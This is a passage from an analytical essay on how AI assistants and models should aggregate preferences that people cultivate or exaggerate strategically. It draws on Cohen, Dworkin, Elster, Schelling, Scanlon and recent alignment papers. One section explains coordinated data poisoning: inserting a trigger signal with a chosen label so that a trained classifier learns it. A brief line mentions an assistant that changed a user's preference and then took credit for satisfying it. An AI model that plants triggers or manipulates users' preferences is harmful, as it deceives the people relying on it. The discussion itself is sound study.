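Dworkin later replied that the distinction between chosen and unchosen tastes could not be maintained, and that a theory built on it would collapse into ordinary equality of welfare. If Louis trained his palate because he couldn't help admiring refinement, his choice rests on an attitude he didn't choose. Cohen had conceded in 1989 that the argument might leave us "up to our necks in the free will problem", but thought that differences of degree would be enough. The more someone knew about the consequences when they chose a taste,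 the less they can complain about them later. Ana knew exactly what she was doing, so by this test she has little ground for complaint.

### What discounting means in a shared house

When egalitarians refuse Louis, he still has his £100 to spend on plovers' eggs. Ana has no separate share to fall back on, because all three housemates get the same temperature. The assistant has to decide what to use in place of her 21 degrees, and its options lead to quite different results.

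| What the assistant does with Ana's 21 | House temperature |
|---|---|
| Counts it in full | 24 |
| Goes back to her old ideal of 23 | 24.7 |
| Leaves her out of the average | 25.5 |

Leaving Ana out punishes her, since it gives her less influence than she had before the cold showers. Going back to 23 is closer to how Cohen treats Louis, because it returns her to the position she would have had without the scheme. But she is still worse off by her new preference. The house is now 3.7 degrees from her ideal, and it would have been 1.7 degrees away if she had left her tastes alone. That difference would discourage the next person from trying the same thing, if they could foresee it.

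### Cancelling the part that depends on the payoff

The comments on *CEV-inspired models*, which discuss Armstrong's model of extrapolated volition, contain a version of this idea designed for an AI. One commenter pointed out that people could gain by flattening their own utility functions. Another suggested that the same might be true of any scheme that ignored the causal origins of people's preferences. But every preference has causal origins, including evolution, and most of them are harmless. A third comment therefore narrowed the concern to the effects of strategic decisions, meaning decisions people made because of how they expected the AI to respond.

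One suggestion for doing this was to work out what people would have been like if they had believed that lying was useless, perhaps because they expected a random dictatorship, and then to apply an efficient rule to the result. Suppose a person's preferences depend on $b$, their beliefs about the rule, and on $h$, everything else in their history:

$$u = F(h, b)$$

The AI replaces $b$ with $b_0$, the belief that nobody can gain by lying, and calculates $u^* = F(h, b_0)$ for everyone. It then chooses the best outcome according to those preferences. In the holiday example, Ann would not have spent the spring reading climbing memoirs if she had expected to gain nothing by it. Her $u^*$ is therefore the scores she started with, and the friends go to Madeira. Armstrong's proof that no efficient rule can be safe from lying does not apply here, because it is about rules that have to rely on what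 people report.

This doesn't require deceiving anyone, because the AI only has to calculate what people would have done. But believing in a random dictatorship would itself give people reasons to change their preferences. Ann might have trained herself to love the beach as much as the Alps, as in the earlier coin-toss example. Her $u^*$ would then be 1 for the Alps, 0.8 for Madeira and 1 for the beach. Adding Bob's scores gives the beach a total of 2, against 1.6 for Madeira, so the assistant books the beach. The real Ann never learned to love the beach, so she gets a holiday worth 0.3 to her. Even if the calculation is perfect, it isn't obvious why a hypothetical Ann's preferences should override the real Ann's.

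A real system would also have to estimate $u^*$ from evidence that people could tamper with. If Ana knew that the assistant discounted recent changes, she could write a diary claiming she had always loved the cold. Relying only on older records would discount every later change, including honest ones. Finding out why each person wants what they want would also require intrusive questions. Cohen imagines an official from the Ministry of Equality asking, "Are you, by any chance, unusually happy today?" People would be even less willing to explain when they began to like cold bedrooms and what they hoped to gain from it.

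Another commenter would leave such questions to the AI. Designers would build a rough first version of extrapolated volition and ask it how the next version should treat people who change their preferences to gain an advantage. But the first version must also combine people's preferences, so people who had already changed theirs would influence its answer.

### Parents, mixed motives and converts

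Somebody in the same discussion asked how far back the AI should look, and whether their children should benefit if they genetically manipulated the children's preferences before birth. A commenter replied that the AI should look as far back as necessary to find out whether a person has their present values because somebody expected those values to benefit someone. That includes looking at decisions by other people who shaped the person. The commenter admitted that it was unclear whose benefit and whose expectations should count.

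Suppose Leo's parents expect that an AI will one day allocate concert halls, and they raise him to care about nothing but the organ. Under Cohen's test, Leo's taste counts in full, because he didn't choose it and can't get rid of it. Under the commenter's test, the AI should ignore it, because his parents gave it to him to gain an advantage. If the AI counts the taste, parents can gain an advantage for their children by shaping their tastes, though nobody may do this for themselves. If the AI ignores it, Leo's one lifelong desire is disregarded because of a plan he had no part in. The angry union members in Schelling's account are in a similar position if they didn't know about their leaders' tactic.

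Even a single person can have several reasons for changing a preference. Suppose Ana wanted to win the argument and had also read that people sleep better in cool rooms. The commenters' test depends on what she would have done without the first reason. If the advice about sleep would have been enough to make her open the window, her preference for 21 counts in full, however much she also enjoyed the thought of beating Ben and Chloe. If she needed both reasons, her preference is discounted entirely, even though half of her motive was innocent. Following Cohen, the assistant could treat this as a matter of degree and count her as wanting 22, which would put the house at 24.3. But Ana probably couldn't say how much of her motive was strategic, and she would have an obvious reason to understate it.

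People who change for an advantage and are later glad they did are an even harder case. Pascal advised unbelievers who wanted to win his wager to go to mass and take holy water, because belief would follow. Similarly, suppose a household assistant excuses churchgoers from Sunday chores. Gwen starts going to church to avoid the vacuuming, and after two years she has become devout. She would never have gone if she hadn't expected it to get her out of chores, so under a strict test of origins she would have to vacuum again. That seems harsh, because her faith now matters to her as much as other believers' faith matters to them.

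But an exemption for sincere converts would undo the rule. If the assistant accepts Gwen's faith because it is now sincere, it must also accept Ana's taste for the cold. It could ask whether each now sees value in the thing itself, as Cohen's later view suggests. By December, though, Ana may also see value in the cold and cite the fresh air as a reason, so this test may not separate them.

Defenders of the rule can reply that if everyone knows about it in advance, nobody has a reason to do as Gwen did and take up a religion for the sake of the chores. This is a good answer for people who are still deciding whether to convert, but it doesn't help those who converted before the rule existed or those whose motives the assistant misjudges.

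### People who have learned to want less

So far, the worry has been that people will want more in order to get more. The social theorist Jon Elster described the opposite process in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable that gives the book its title, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides they were sour anyway. Elster called preferences like this adaptive, because they adjust to what people can get.

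Suppose Chloe grew up in a house where nobody was allowed to touch the heating. She would be most comfortable at 26 but long ago stopped wanting anything above 24, so she asks the assistant for 24. If Ana honestly asks for 23 and Ben for 25, the average is 24, the same temperature Ana's cold showers would have produced if Chloe had asked for 26. A test for strategic motives would detect Ana's cold showers but miss Chloe's adaptation, because Chloe wasn't trying to influence anyone. Used by itself, such a test reduces the influence of people who have trained themselves to ask for more, without helping those who have learned to ask for less.

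Cohen's distinction between chosen and unchosen tastes has a similar weakness. *Sovereign Virtue*, Prospect's review of Dworkin's later book of that name, repeats Amartya Sen's observation that men generally learn to expect more from life than women do, so it takes more resources to satisfy them. The men didn't choose their upbringing, so on Cohen's view they have a claim to have their expensive expectations met. The women are satisfied with less, so they have no shortfall in welfare. Cohen's wider notion of advantage gives them some protection, since people can have a claim to resources even when they are content without them. A system that learns only from preferences doesn't give them this protection, because it only has information about how content they are.

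Elster also distinguished between adaptation that people don't notice and the deliberate shaping of one's own character, as when a Stoic trains to want only what is within reach. Elster thought more highly of the deliberate kind because the person is in charge of it. The test for strategic motives reverses this, since it discounts changes people made to themselves on purpose and accepts those that happened without their noticing. The two positions can be partly reconciled, because a Stoic who learns to want less imposes nothing on other people, whereas Ana is making the house colder for Ben and Chloe. But then the reason to discount a change is that it burdens other people, not that it was deliberate.

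Correcting for adaptation is difficult because someone has to decide what Chloe would have wanted if she hadn't adapted. An assistant that quietly changed her 24 to 26 would be overruling her, since she says she is happy with 24. It could instead heat her bedroom to 26 for a week and ask again. If she then prefers 26, that is some evidence that she had only given up on it, although the warm week might equally have changed her preference. The assistant would also have to avoid doing what Bob's did, which was to change what he wanted and then take credit for satisfying him.

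### Sincere ill will

Some preferences that were not acquired for advantage are still very harmful. Thomas Cederborg, a critic of extrapolated volition, has drawn attention to people who sincerely want other people's wishes to go unfulfilled. Hal, for example, was brought up to despise Ivy's religion and wants none of her wishes to be fulfilled. He didn't acquire this preference to gain an advantage, and he would have it whatever rule the AI used, so a test based on how preferences were acquired would not discount it.

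Suppose an AI chooses a trip by adding up people's scores, and Ivy gives the Alps 1, Madeira 0.5 and the beach 0. Hal only wants Ivy to be unhappy, so he scores them 0, 0.5 and 1. Each trip then totals 1, so Hal has cancelled Ivy's vote. With a second person like Hal, the totals become 1, 1.5 and 2, and the AI picks the beach, the trip Ivy likes least.

Bargaining can make matters worse. If the parties will draw lots for control of everything unless they reach an agreement, Ivy has much more to fear from Hal winning than from someone who only wants a cold bedroom, so she will give up more to avoid the draw. Hal gets more out of the bargain because he is malicious, although he never planned to use his malice as a threat.

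To deal with Hal, designers have to judge both what people want and how they came to want it. Cohen discusses John Rawls's argument that the pleasure people take in discriminating against others, or in reducing others' liberty, should not count in deciding what is just. Cohen accepts this and thinks the natural response is to count only inoffensive welfare. That would exclude Hal's wish without anyone having to look into his childhood.

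Somebody must still decide which preferences are offensive, and a simple rule can't settle the question. An AI that ignored every wish for someone else to be disappointed would ignore a chess player's wish to win, and also a mother's wish that the man stalking her daughter never find out her daughter's address.

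## The view that strategic preferences are the person's own

Defenders of the fourth view doubt the assumption behind treating strategy as contamination, which is that a system would understand people correctly if they stopped trying to influence it. A system may start with a wrong picture of somebody, and acting strategically may be the only way that person can correct it. Defenders also point out that people haggle, plan and limit their own future choices elsewhere in life, and nobody thinks their wishes count for less because of it. On this view, the taste for cold that Ana worked all autumn to develop is at least as much hers as one she might have picked up from her parents without noticing.

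### Turning down a song you like

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) describes a man who opens a music app while working. He wants calm music, but he also likes a singer whose songs distract him. The model splits him into a reflective part, which decides whether to accept each recommendation, and an impulsive part, which decides how long he keeps listening. The app recommends whatever it predicts will keep people listening longest.

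Suppose calm music is worth 10 to Omar each time and the singer is worth 8, but he listens to the singer for 40 minutes on average and to calm music for only 20. If he accepts everything, the app gets the most listening time by recommending the singer, even if it knows exactly what he wants. To change that, Omar has to turn the singer down more than half the time, so that the singer brings the app less than 20 minutes per recommendation on average.

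Refusing costs him something he would have enjoyed. Say most people using the app like the singer best, so it recommends the singer to everyone at first. If Omar refuses, he gets nothing this time, but he has shown that he is not like the others, and the app plays him calm music from then on. He gives up 8 now to gain 2 each time afterwards. If he values each recommendation at a fraction $\gamma$ of the one before, his effective horizon is $1/(1-\gamma)$ recommendations, and Shirali proves that refusing pays only if

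$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

where $r_b$ is the value of the calm music and $r_a$ the value of the singer. Omar therefore has to look at least 5 recommendations ahead. If he is less patient than that, he accepts the singer every time and loses 2 each time for as long as he uses the app.

Shirali then adds a small button that Omar can press to show he doesn't want the singer. Pressing it takes a little effort, at a cost of $c$. He now presses it whenever the singer comes up, but still listens just under half the time. If $c$ is 1, he gets about 3 from the first recommendation instead of nothing, and the horizon he needs falls to

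$$\frac{r_b - (q\,r_a - c)}{r_b - r_a}$$

where $q$ is the time he spends on calm music divided by the time he spends on the singer, here a half. The table shows how much foresight he needs if he likes the singer more or less than this.

| Value of the singer | Horizon needed without the button | Horizon needed with the button |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 6.5 |

The app still maximises listening time, so the button works only because Omar often turns the singer off as well. If he pressed the button but listened anyway, the app would keep recommending the singer.

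By the definition applied to Ana, Omar is exaggerating, because he rejects music he likes as if it were worthless to him. But a system that corrected for this and relied on his unstrategic behaviour instead would play him the singer all afternoon. Patience allowed the poacher in the conservation example to deceive a ranger, whereas here it allows a user to get what he wants from an app optimised for something else.

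This is a good defence of steering when the system has the wrong goal, as in Shirali's other examples, such as a chatbot that charges by the call and draws out its conversation with an engineer who wants a quick answer. The defence is weaker when the system is already trying to serve the user. Shirali notes that a platform could also reduce the burden by maximising something other than engagement. The model assumes that users know what each option is worth to them and that the algorithm knows their strategies. Steering counts as a correction because the model defines the reflective part's values as the user's true interests.

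Steering can also affect other people. Suppose the app can't yet tell its users apart and looks only one recommendation ahead. If more than half of its users, like Omar, always refuse the singer, it will start everyone with calm music, and the singer's fans will have to steer it instead.

### Groups that change their data together

One person has little influence over a model trained on millions of people's data, but an organised group can have a lot. In algorithmic collective action, people agree to change the data they supply so that a model trained on it behaves differently. Delivery drivers have done this to seek better pay, and music fans have done it to promote an artist. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) presents it as something users can do alongside the efforts of regulators and companies, which makes it attractive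 to people who have no say in either.

Hardt and colleagues proved in 2023 that even a small group can succeed. Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Sync or Sink*, restate the result. Members put an agreed signal into their data, such as an unusual word, and attach the label they want the model to learn. Suppose the group supplies a share $\alpha$ of the training data, and the model predicts labels as well as that data allows. It will then give the group's label to anything containing the signal with a probability of at least

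$$1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\xi\,\Delta$$

Here $\xi$ is how common the signal is in everyone else's data, and $\Delta$, which is at most 1, measures how strongly that data links the signal to another label. Even if $\Delta$ is 1, a group that supplies 1% of the data is guaranteed to succeed at least 90% of the time with a signal that appears in one in a thousand of everyone else's records. If the signal appears in one in a hundred, the guarantee drops to 1%.

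Karan and colleagues extend the result to include a second set of people whose data conflict with the first group's. These people may be a rival group, or members of the first group who misunderstood the instructions. The guarantee weakens as this second set grows and as more of its data link the first group's signal to a different label. If a rival group of the same size always uses the same signal for a different label, the guarantee disappears. In earlier simulations of this situation, both groups' success rates fell sharply.

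Battiloro and colleagues prove similar guarantees for any number of groups, and groups that want the same label don't count as competitors. Their later paper, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), shows how a group can calculate its own guarantee while knowing little about the others' sizes and plans.

Karan and colleagues tested how mistakes by members of a group affect its attempt to manipulate a model that reads résumés and predicts suitable careers. Members were told to insert a curly bracket every 20 words and label their résumés "software developer". When they supplied about 100 of the 20,000 training résumés (0.5%) and all followed the instructions, the model classed nearly every résumé with the brackets as a software developer's. When many of them used the wrong character and a random label, that share fell below 60%. A group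 half as large, with mistakes in 10% of its résumés, did better than the larger group with mistakes in 40%.

These results support the claim that people without formal power can influence a system, but the same methods would work for a group with nothing true to say. Battiloro and colleagues imagine a waterfront neighbourhood whose residents test their houses for flooding, interview each other, and then coordinate their posts so that the city's software recommends rain gardens. Those residents would be giving the city accurate information, whereas a curly bracket contains no information about whether somebody can write software. Karan and colleagues acknowledge that groups could use the technique maliciously. The technique also favours groups that are good at following instructions, so fifty disciplined lobbyists might have more influence than a hundred tired drivers.

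### Tied to the mast

In Homer's story, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Jon Elster, who wrote about the fox and the grapes, made this the standard example of self-binding. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), he writes that people might want fewer options because they fear that passion will carry them away, that their preferences will change, or that they will abandon a plan when it is time to act. They can protect themselves by removing an option, making it harder or slower to get, or making sure they don't find out about it. Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her requests for unhealthy food, could also have asked it to make her wait an hour or to hide the restaurants.

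Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, separates this from ordinary planning. Someone who expects to want a late film usually books a hotel room with a television. Schelling describes a guest who asks for a room without one because they expect to want the film, and who would even pay extra to have the set disconnected. Defenders of the fourth view see this as a clear case of strategy that expresses what a person wants. A system that ignored the request as an attempt to manipulate future behaviour would be ignoring the guest's considered wishes.

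The law gives people surprisingly little help with this. Schelling points out that it enforces promises to others, which he considers a kind of freedom because people who give up some of their own choices "gain influence over the choices of others". But it doesn't enforce vows, which are promises people make only to themselves. Customers can't authorise a weight-loss resort to hold them after they ask to leave. People can, however, join the army to acquire discipline, because the army has its own interest in keeping them.

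An AI assistant could enforce vows that no court would, so Schelling's worries about legal enforcement apply to it too. The part of a person that wants to drink might bind the part that wants to stop. Someone who has sworn off cigarettes may learn that they are dying and might as well smoke. Schelling was most impressed by the objection that other people may demand "voluntary" vows. A Los Angeles judge offered probation instead of six months in custody to a mother convicted of welfare fraud if she agreed to sterilisation. If couples could give up the right to divorce when they applied for a marriage licence, refusing might look like a lack of love. Schelling concluded that society should experiment cautiously, and tended to think the dangers were smallest when the government was not the enforcer.

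### Instructions for a future illness

Some psychiatric patients give a version of Ulysses's order through a self-binding directive, often called a Ulysses contract. While well, they agree to compulsory admission and treatment if they become ill in a way they describe. A person with bipolar disorder, for example, may know that early in a manic episode they will refuse help and spend their savings.

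Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, compared three legal systems and found that only the Netherlands explicitly provided for self-binding directives. A Dutch patient must be at least 16, and an independent doctor must confirm that they have mental capacity, the ability to make treatment decisions based on their own values. The directive must set a maximum length of treatment. Legal authorisation to act on a directive can take more than four weeks, a serious drawback for a document intended for emergencies. German law makes advance refusals of treatment binding, but patients can't order their own compulsory treatment on conditions they choose.

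The Mental Health Act 2025, which covers England and Wales, requires health authorities to arrange help for people who want to write "advance choice documents" (under the heading *Help and information for patients*). These state a person's decisions, wishes or feelings in case they later lack capacity, but unlike a Ulysses contract, they don't bind the person to treatment. Camden Council's *Guidance and resources about the Mental Health Act 2025* tells staff not to expect substantial changes before 2027. One London health trust started early, and *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) reports 77 documents so far. Staff said their caseloads left too little time for the work, and patients doubted that anyone would find or honour the documents in a crisis.

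Many people with bipolar disorder like the idea of binding themselves in advance. In *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021) analysed the views of 565 people, 82% of whom were in favour. Of those in favour, 89% said that illness distorted their thinking. Of the 65 people who rejected the idea, 40% said that their thinking when ill was valid. Under 6% of the people who received the survey completed it, so the true level of support may be quite different.

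There is also some evidence that planning ahead helps. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* cites two meta-analyses, which found that advance statements reduced compulsory admissions by 25% and 23%. These figures show that it helps to ask people what they want while they are well. But they cover advance statements in general, including non-binding crisis plans, so they can't show that overriding people later also helps.

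In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks students how the crew knew which Ulysses to trust. The usual answer in psychiatric law is a test of mental capacity, but the test is least useful when a directive could do the most good. Patients want doctors to act on the first warning signs, when the patient may still have capacity. Scholten and colleagues consider it impermissible to override a refusal from someone with capacity. Yet *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* observes that doctors would usually have to enforce such contracts while the patient was still legally competent. The same problem arises for an assistant that Alice has told to refuse her orders, because she is competent when she asks for a burger.

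### Who pays for a commitment

Alice's instruction limits only Alice, while Ana's orchids make the house colder for Ben and Chloe. This suggests a limit on the fourth view, under which a system could honour commitments that protect people from their own weakness but ignore those they make to gain leverage over others. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) draws a similar distinction between nonstrategic and strategic precommitment. One test is whether the person would still want the commitment if nobody else reacted to it. Alice would want hers even if she lived alone, but Ana would not have taken in the orchids if she had expected the assistant to ignore them.

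Elster's other work gives reasons to doubt that the line is so clear. In *Preface and Acknowledgments*, which opens a book on self-binding, Elster (2000) notes that people may bind themselves against anger but may also bind themselves to anger to get their way. Elster had once treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves, but came to think there was more truth in the historian Jens Arup Seip's view that political actors only ever try to bind others. Elster adds that even Ulysses constrained others, by putting wax in his rowers' ears.

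A commitment can also pass the test and still seriously harm other people. Patients sign Ulysses contracts to protect themselves, but some participants in the studies that Scholten and colleagues compared worried that admitting a patient under such a contract could take a bed from someone in greater need. This worry was less prominent in Germany, which had 1.30 psychiatric beds per 1,000 people in 2021, than in the UK, which had 0.34. So how much a contract affects other patients can depend on how many beds are available.

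A strike pledge can both protect people from their own weakness and give them leverage over others. Suppose a hundred delivery drivers, inspired by the #DeclineNow campaign among DoorDash workers, pledge to refuse any order that pays less than £6. When the rent is due, each will be tempted by an order that pays £4, and the pledge helps them resist. But they have a reason to resist only because they hope the platform will raise its rates. By the test, the pledge is therefore leverage, and the burden falls on the platform and its customers. A pricing system that discounted leverage would correctly estimate that the drivers would really accept £4, and would keep offering it. The drivers made the pledge to stop the platform from taking advantage of their willingness to accept that rate.

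The drivers can be distinguished from Ana because they only withhold their own work, to which the platform has no right. Ana exposes herself to a loss and relies on the assistant's concern for her to impose the cold on her housemates. This distinction also protects Ann, who promised to pay her sister a large sum if she went anywhere but the Alps. Ann withheld only her own consent to a joint holiday, and Bob still ended up with 0.4 instead of 0.8. Anyone who supports the drivers and objects to Ann needs a further reason, perhaps that the drivers are in a weak position and have no other way to negotiate. That is a judgement about fairness, which a system can't infer from a record of people's preferences.

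A vow of conscience has an innocent motive, but honoring it can still burden other people. Suppose Nadia vows never to eat from a pan that has held meat. She would keep the vow if she lived alone, so it passes the test. But her house has only one pan, and her housemates like bacon. If the assistant bans meat from the kitchen, they lose as much as if she had made the vow to annoy them. The assistant could instead respect the vow by never serving her food from that pan, while letting the others cook what they like. It could also suggest buying a second pan.

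If a commitment is a person's own, they may also have to bear its costs, as Dworkin thought Louis should bear the cost of his taste for claret. The assistant could accept that Ana will lose £300 if the orchids die, set the temperature without regard to them, and offer to help her find them another home. Many households would split the price of Nadia's pan but leave Ana to pay for the orchids, although both women would lose something by breaking their commitments. To justify the difference, the housemates would probably say that Nadia made her vow because of what she believes and Ana took in the orchids to get her way. They would then be judging commitments by people's reasons for making them, as supporters of the third view do.

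## The view that claims should not rest on strength of preference

People who hold the fifth view think the assistant went wrong as soon as it let a stronger or more extreme wish count as a claim to more of a shared house. If wanting something more doesn't entitle anyone to more of it, nobody gains by exaggerating, cultivating or committing to a wish. People who hold this view would therefore not need to find out why Ana took in the orchids or how she came to like the cold.

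If the housemates divide control equally, each sets the thermostat every third night. Ana gets 23 degrees on her nights. If she learned to love 21, only her own nights would become colder, while Ben's would stay at 25 and Chloe's at 26. The orchids would get her no extra nights and would die on Ben's first night, so she would have no reason to take them in.

Taking turns has the same drawback as a coin toss, though. If Ann and Bob chose their holiday this way, they would alternate between the Alps and the beach and never see Madeira. Supporters of this view therefore have to explain what claims do rest on, and how people can show what matters most to them without gaining leverage.

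### Food and a monument

In *Preference and urgency*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975) asked how moral arguments should compare different people's gains and losses. A subjective standard uses only the preferences of the people affected, while an objective standard uses something else, such as whether they have enough to eat.

Scanlon imagines a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. Suppose his neighbours could help him with either with the same effort. If claims followed strength of preference, he would have a stronger claim to help with the monument than to help with getting enough to eat. Scanlon denies that it is even as strong. Under an objective standard, a man who trained himself to care only about the monument would be entitled to as much help with food as before and no more help with the monument. John Rawls makes a similar point in a passage that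 the collection *Preferences* uses as an epigraph. He says that the strength of a desire doesn't show that we ought to satisfy it, just as the strength of a conviction doesn't show that it is true.

Scanlon admitted that the argument was incomplete. Our intuitions favour an objective standard, but the reasons for adopting one seemed to him "inconclusive and possibly circular". For example, we might say that hunger creates a strong claim because people owe each other help with food, and then say that they owe this help because the claim is strong.

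Two decades later, in *The Status of Well-Being* (1996), Scanlon argued that this was less of a problem than it looked. The measures that people use in moral argument already contain ideas about what we owe each other. Rawls, for example, compared people's incomes, liberties and social bases of self-respect, and Amartya Sen compared what they are able to do and be. Two people can be equal by either measure although one is much happier, because both measures cover only what social institutions are responsible for. A justification can include moral assumptions without being circular, as long as it doesn't assume the principle it is meant to support.

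If Scanlon is right, designers can't work out people's claims from preference data alone, because they also have to decide which interests people must help each other with. This matters less for an assistant with one user. Scanlon thinks a friend may have good reason to help you become an artist even if you would be better off in another career, and a personal assistant could help its user build a monument for similar reasons. But an assistant that divides things among several people can't treat each person's ambitions as a claim on the others.

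### Equal budgets

Neither Ann nor Bob needs to see the Alps, so urgency gives no reason to favor either of them. Dworkin argued against giving Louis a bigger allowance for his expensive tastes, then proposed a theory of equality of resources, which suggests giving Ann and Bob equal means.

Dworkin imagines shipwreck survivors who each get the same number of clamshells and bid for everything on their island. The division passes his "envy test" if nobody would swap their bundle for anyone else's. As Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2022) explains, Dworkin wants people's shares to reflect the tastes of both those who get something and those who go without it. The auction does this through prices, which rise when other people want the same things.

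Suppose four survivors on an island have 100 shells each to spend on 40 bottles of claret and 400 eggs. If they all spend half their shells on claret and half on eggs, claret costs 5 shells a bottle, eggs cost half a shell each, and everybody gets the same. Then one of them, Louis, cultivates a taste for claret and spends 90 shells on it. The price of claret rises to 6 shells and the price of eggs falls to 0.4.

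| | Bottles of claret | Eggs |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, before Louis changes | 10 | 100 |
| Louis, afterwards | 15 | 25 |
| Each of the others, afterwards | 8⅓ | 125 |

Louis has given up 75 eggs for five more bottles. The others could still buy 10 bottles and 100 eggs, because an equal share of everything on the island always costs exactly one person's budget. When the aim was equal welfare, everyone else had to subsidise his new taste.

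The auction even reverses the usual incentive to exaggerate. Louis's own bids push up the price of claret, so he gains by seeming less keen on it than he is. If he would always spend nine-tenths of his budget on claret at fixed prices, a standard model of such tastes implies that he does best here by spending about 86 shells instead of 90. With thousands of bidders, he would barely affect the price, so he would gain almost nothing by understating his taste.

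In *Dworkin's auction* (2004), Joseph Heath objects that Dworkin misunderstands how the auction works and wrongly suggests a conceptual connection between it and the envy test. A division can pass the test without an auction, for instance if everyone gets identical bundles, and an auction with unequal budgets can fail it. Equal budgets protect the others from Louis, since he has no more shells than they do.

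### Stressing one issue uses up influence on others

Ann and Bob can't buy separate holidays with clamshells, because they are going together. But they can have equal budgets of influence if they have several things to decide.

Suppose Ann and Bob must choose a destination and a means of transport for a shared trip. Ann wants to take the train to the mountains, and Bob wants to fly to the beach. Getting the destination she wants is worth 2 to Ann, and getting the transport she wants is worth 1. For Bob, the destination is worth 1 and the transport 2. If the assistant tosses a coin for each decision, each of them can expect 1.5 in total. If it asks how much they care, both can claim to care a great deal about everything. So it asks each of them to mark the one decision that matters more to them. A marked preference beats an unmarked one, and a coin toss settles any decision that both or neither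 of them marked. Ann marks the destination and Bob marks the transport, so they fly to the mountains and each gets 2.

Ann can't do better by lying, whichever decision Bob marks:

| Ann's expected result | Bob marks transport | Bob marks destination |
|---|---|---|
| Ann marks destination (honest) | 2 | 1.5 |
| Ann marks transport | 1.5 | 1 |

Nor would it help her to want everything ten times as much, because she would still have only one mark.

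Jackson and Sonnenschein generalise this idea in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (2005). In one of their examples, two people vote on many unrelated questions, and each is equally likely to value a proposal at −2, −1, 1 or 2. The rule makes them use each number on a quarter of the questions, then picks the option with the higher total on each question as if every answer were true. A voter who swapped a 1 and a 2 would gain influence on the question they cared about less and lose it on the one they cared about more.

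As the number of linked decisions grows, the average result provably approaches what an efficient rule would achieve if everyone were honest. This requires no payments and no common unit of utility, and the most that a conspiring group can gain approaches zero. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns rules under which nobody can ever gain by lying. This result only requires people to expect honesty to serve them best, given what they believe about the others.

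The number of decisions has to be large because people's real preferences seldom fit the quota. Even someone who answers as honestly as the quota allows must misstate about a third of their answers on average with four questions, and about 7% with 100. Hortala-Vallve (2007), in *Inefficiencies on Linking Decisions*, notes that linking decisions achieves full efficiency only in the limit, as the number of decisions grows.

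People can also gain by lying if they know too much about each other. Suppose Ann learns that Bob also wants to go to the mountains and will mark the transport. If she honestly marks the destination, they go to the mountains by plane and she gets 2. If she marks the transport instead, they still go to the mountains but toss a coin between train and plane, so she can expect 2.5. Jackson and Sonnenschein avoid this by assuming that people's preferences are independent across decisions and that nobody sees the others' preferences.

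Their quotas may also be unequal. Each person's quota matches how often they are likely to hold each preference. If the assistant believed that Ann felt strongly about most things, it would let her say so more often, which would give her a reason to build up a record of strong feelings. A designer who rejects strength of preference as a basis for claims should therefore give everyone the same quota, even if this somewhat reduces total welfare.

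Developers could set a similar limit for labelers by letting each person mark an answer as "much better" in only ten of every hundred comparisons. Someone who used these marks to make a chatbot use more emojis would then have fewer left to influence its accuracy. Unlike schemes that charge labelers money for influence, this one would not favour the rich.

### Norms for the job

Budgets change how much influence people have, but the system still aims to satisfy their preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system should instead follow norms suited to its role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate and agree on those norms.

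Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue, for example, that self-driving cars should follow the rules of the road. Under such rules, a passenger desperate to get to a party has no more right of way than anyone else. An ambulance does, but only because people have agreed that medical emergencies come first. A general-purpose assistant's role is to be a good assistant, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest would admit when it doesn't know what its user wants, leave hard choices to the user, and refuse to harm other people directly.

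On this view, preferences are useful only as evidence. Suppose developers ask users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that could write copyrighted stories, and most say yes. A system that aggregated these answers would write the stories. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that copyright holders might instead have a veto, because they could reasonably reject a rule that ignored their ownership. This test comes from contractualism, Scanlon's later moral theory. Users could not override the veto just by wanting the stories, no matter how many of them did or how strongly.

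Agreed norms still leave some room to gain influence by exaggerating. Suppose the housemates agree that the shared rooms should always be between 22 and 25 degrees. The assistant still has to pick a temperature in that range. If it averages their requests, Ana can exaggerate as before. The housemates therefore also need a norm for sharing out whatever choice remains, perhaps by a rota.

People may not agree on norms at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that an AI system could follow norms people would hypothetically agree to, or that people could use separate systems when their choices hardly affect one another. The first suggestion could again favour people who can do well without a deal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a stricter condition, under which each norm must be justified to everyone on grounds that none of them can reasonably reject, and a person's ability to hold out longer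 than others would probably not be such a ground.

Others have since developed or criticised the proposal. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) accepts agreement as the ideal but recommends less demanding approximations when time and information are short. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, uses the example of hospitals to show that pooling preferences could obscure the difference between nurses' and physicians' roles. Nurses may focus on holistic care and physicians on accurate diagnosis.

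Ghafouri and colleagues agree that satisfying preferences is the wrong aim, but they warn that people with unacceptable values may negotiate norms that endorse those values. For instance, Hal and enough allies might agree that Ivy's religion deserves no protection. They therefore want a minimum standard that nobody can negotiate away. But someone has to write that standard too, and *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that not even experts in ethics would agree on a single list of values.

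*Against Coercion* also says that standard reinforcement learning methods don't train on principled criteria at all. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues disagree, pointing out that labelers in RLHF usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, not whether they like it. Both sides are partly right, because labelers may apply a standard while the reward model learns something else. Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that ratings vary with length and formatting, which shows how this could happen.

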